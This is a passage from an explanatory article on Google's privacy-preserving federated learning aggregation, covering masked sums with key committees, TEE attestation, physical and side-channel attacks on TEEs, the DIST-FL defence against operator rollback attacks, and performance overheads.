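| A | 12 | 3 | 12 + 21 = 33 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 7 + 63 = 70 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 20 + 35 = 55 |

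The encrypted values add up to 158, which wraps around to 58. The keys add up to 17, and 7 × 17 is 119, which wraps around to 19. Subtracting 19 from 58 gives 39, the correct total. The server therefore needs only the sum of the keys, and that sum does not decrypt any single phone's value.

The real scheme uses long lists of numbers and adds small random errors, which rounding removes at the end. The errors prevent an attacker from solving for the keys with ordinary algebra, and they make finding the keys as hard as solving certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

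A small committee of phones helps the server obtain the 17 without learning the 3, 9 or 5. Gascón and Raykova describe the committee only briefly, but their account matches Willow, a published protocol that works as follows:

1. The committee members jointly create a public key. Each holds only a share of the matching decryption key.
2. Every contributing phone encrypts its one-time key with the committee's public key and sends it along with its encrypted value. This is the phone's single message.
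3. The server adds up the encrypted one-time keys, which gives an encrypted 17.
4. Enough committee members apply their shares to the encrypted 17, and the server combines their answers to decrypt it.
5. The server uses the 17 to unlock the total.

In Google's version, the total that the committee helps unlock also includes differential privacy noise, so the server might see 43 when the true total is 39. Committee members must take part in several exchanges, but Google asks each phone to serve only rarely and only when it is available.

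Google intends to use the system in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features such as protection from unwanted content. Google wants to measure how often its classifiers are right without seeing the content that triggered them. Gascón and Raykova write that SafetyCore "will" use the system, so their post describes a planned use rather than results.

### What the committee has to check

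A dishonest server could give the committee only C's encrypted key and claim it was the sum. The committee would return 5, and the server would calculate 55 − 35 = 20. In Google's design, attestation is meant to prevent this by proving that the server runs the published aggregation program.

If an attacker could only read the TEE's memory, the committee's encryption would still protect each phone's value. An attacker who could also change the program might be able to present one phone's data to the committee as the total, unless somebody outside the TEE checked the sum. Gascón and Raykova do not describe such a check. An operator with enough fake phones on the committee would not need this deception.

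Willow assigns this check to a separate committee, whose work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *WillowFold*, by Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), including Gascón and Raykova, replaces most of this work with a short proof. For eight million clients, the proof is under 60 kilobytes, and a verifier can check it in under a second. The paper also closes a gap in Willow's security proof, which had not ruled out attacks that use related ciphertexts. An announcement of a rival protocol, TACITA, on the news service of the cryptography association IACR (2025) claims that Willow does not stop the server from manipulating ciphertexts, a weakness that would matter most if the TEE failed.

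The extra layer also limits what the server can compute, since it supports sums but not running Gemma on a transcript. A TEE that decrypts each upload can clip or reject it, but with the extra layer, the phones would have to prove that their encrypted values are within bounds, as in RoFL.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

The first version of Google's system does not defend against physical attacks, side channels or flaws in the processor. A *side channel* reveals secrets through effects of a computation, such as its timing or the order in which it uses memory, even while the data stay encrypted.

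AMD's memory encryption always gives the same value at the same address the same encrypted form, so an observer can tell whether a value has changed. The host system can also track which pages of memory a program uses. According to Eichner and colleagues, AMD's protection does not prevent this, and AMD advises programmers to write code whose memory use does not depend on secrets. Google's 2024 implementation had no such measures.

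The most damaging leak from this service would be the ledger's private keys, which would decrypt every upload encrypted for them. Leaking the noise would do less harm but would still break the privacy guarantee. An attacker who learned that the noise was +4 could subtract it from the published 43 to recover the true value, 39.

Researchers keep finding new attacks, and Gascón and Raykova cite two recent ones, SNPeek and TDXray, as a reason for adding the cryptographic layer. In October 2025, academic researchers published a physical attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and recovered secret keys from systems with Intel's and AMD's protections. On Intel systems, these included keys for signing attestations, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine look protected. Intel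 and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside the scope of their protections.

That exclusion matters because whoever runs the data centre has physical access to the machines. The service protects well against an employee who works through software or a hacker who breaks in remotely, but much less against a company willing to physically open its own servers.

### Running the same round twice

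An operator can also attack a TEE without breaking its hardware. The operator controls the power, the storage and the network, so it can restart a program from an older saved state (a *rollback*) and decide which messages the program receives. In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how an operator could use this control against federated learning.

Suppose a TEE averages the values from A, B and C and releases 13. The operator rolls it back, withholds C's message, and gets an average of 9.5. C's value is then

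3 × 13 − 2 × 9.5 = 20

The operator can do this to every client with one rollback each. If the server uses Krum, which selects a single client's update and uses it unchanged, the operator removes clients one at a time to identify whose update it was. Wu and colleagues give a factorial upper limit on the number of runs, but their procedure needs far fewer. With 50 clients, it takes at most 49 + 48 + ... + 1 = 1,225 runs.

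The operator can also exclude clients to bias the model. In one simulation, the operator excluded clients with pictures of trucks, and the model's accuracy on trucks was 12.5 percent, compared with 84.0 percent under DIST-FL.

DIST-FL spreads the server's work over 2f + 1 servers with TEEs, of which up to f may be malicious. With f = 1, there are three servers, and a round runs as follows:

1. The servers choose the clients with a random seed that they recorded in the previous round, so nobody can repeat the draw until they like the result.
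2. The clients train and send encrypted updates to the servers.
3. One server, the leader for that round, publishes a list of the updates it has received. The others send any that are missing.
4. The leader needs confirmation from f + 1 servers, here two, before it can aggregate. At least one of them must be honest, so the leader cannot quietly leave out an update that the honest server has.
5. The leader's TEE computes the aggregate and adds it, still encrypted, to a record that the servers share and can only extend. It reveals the result only after that, so a rolled-back server cannot produce a different result for the same round.

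Wu and colleagues tested DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines in three cities, with up to 3,400 clients in total and at most 50 per round. They report six times the throughput of comparable secure systems. With a 13.1 MB model, a version that put every client's update into the shared record took 142 seconds per round, 14 times as long as a single TEE. DIST-FL took about twice as long as a single TEE, or roughly 20 seconds per round. With 50 clients, that would be about 2.5 updates per second.

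DIST-FL and a single TEE both reached about 84 percent accuracy, but DIST-FL took 2,350 seconds and the single TEE took 1,210. The abstract's claim that DIST-FL matches a single TEE's performance is therefore true only of accuracy. DIST-FL also needs its three servers to be under separate control, because a company that ran all three could roll them back together.

Wu and colleagues rate Google's design as safe from replayed aggregation, because the ledger limits how often a program can use each upload. Google also runs several copies of the ledger that must agree on its record. The researchers rate the design as vulnerable to biased selection, since the operator still decides which uploads reach the processing program. If the TEE adds enough noise, biased selection threatens the quality of the model more than anyone's privacy. In a system without noise, an operator who let only one upload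 through would see that upload exactly.

### How much slower is a TEE?

Eichner and colleagues give no figures for the overhead, but they report that it is much larger for programs that move a lot of data in and out than for those that mainly compute, because the machine has to copy data into protected memory and decrypt it there.

As an independent guide to the overhead, the ExclaveFL tests showed a slowdown of up to 9 percent on AMD's protected virtual machines. Google's service has to read a very large number of small encrypted uploads, so its overhead could well be higher.

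The need to use ordinary processors may be the larger drawback. In 2024, few graphics processors or other AI chips supported this kind of protection. Recorder's language model runs on AMD processors, and Lagzdin and Ramage leave the protected use of Google's own AI chips to future work.

### Why a client can still read the model

All these protections apply to data on its way to the server and while the server processes it. When phones compute the updates, the service has to send each phone a usable model, and the phone's owner can copy the parameters from its memory. Attestation does not prevent this, because it only lets the phone check the server. Eichner and colleagues note that TEEs are not widely available on phones, and attempts to shield a model on the client's device have had weaknesses.

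Even if the server is perfectly protected, a malicious client can still use the model for evasion attacks. It can also use the model for membership inference, though the TEE's noise limits this.

Training entirely inside TEEs keeps the intermediate models from the clients, so they cannot subtract one broadcast from the next. But a keyboard model runs on the phone, so the phone's owner can still read the finished version. Google could prevent this by keeping the model on its servers, but phones would then have to send what people type to those servers for every prediction.
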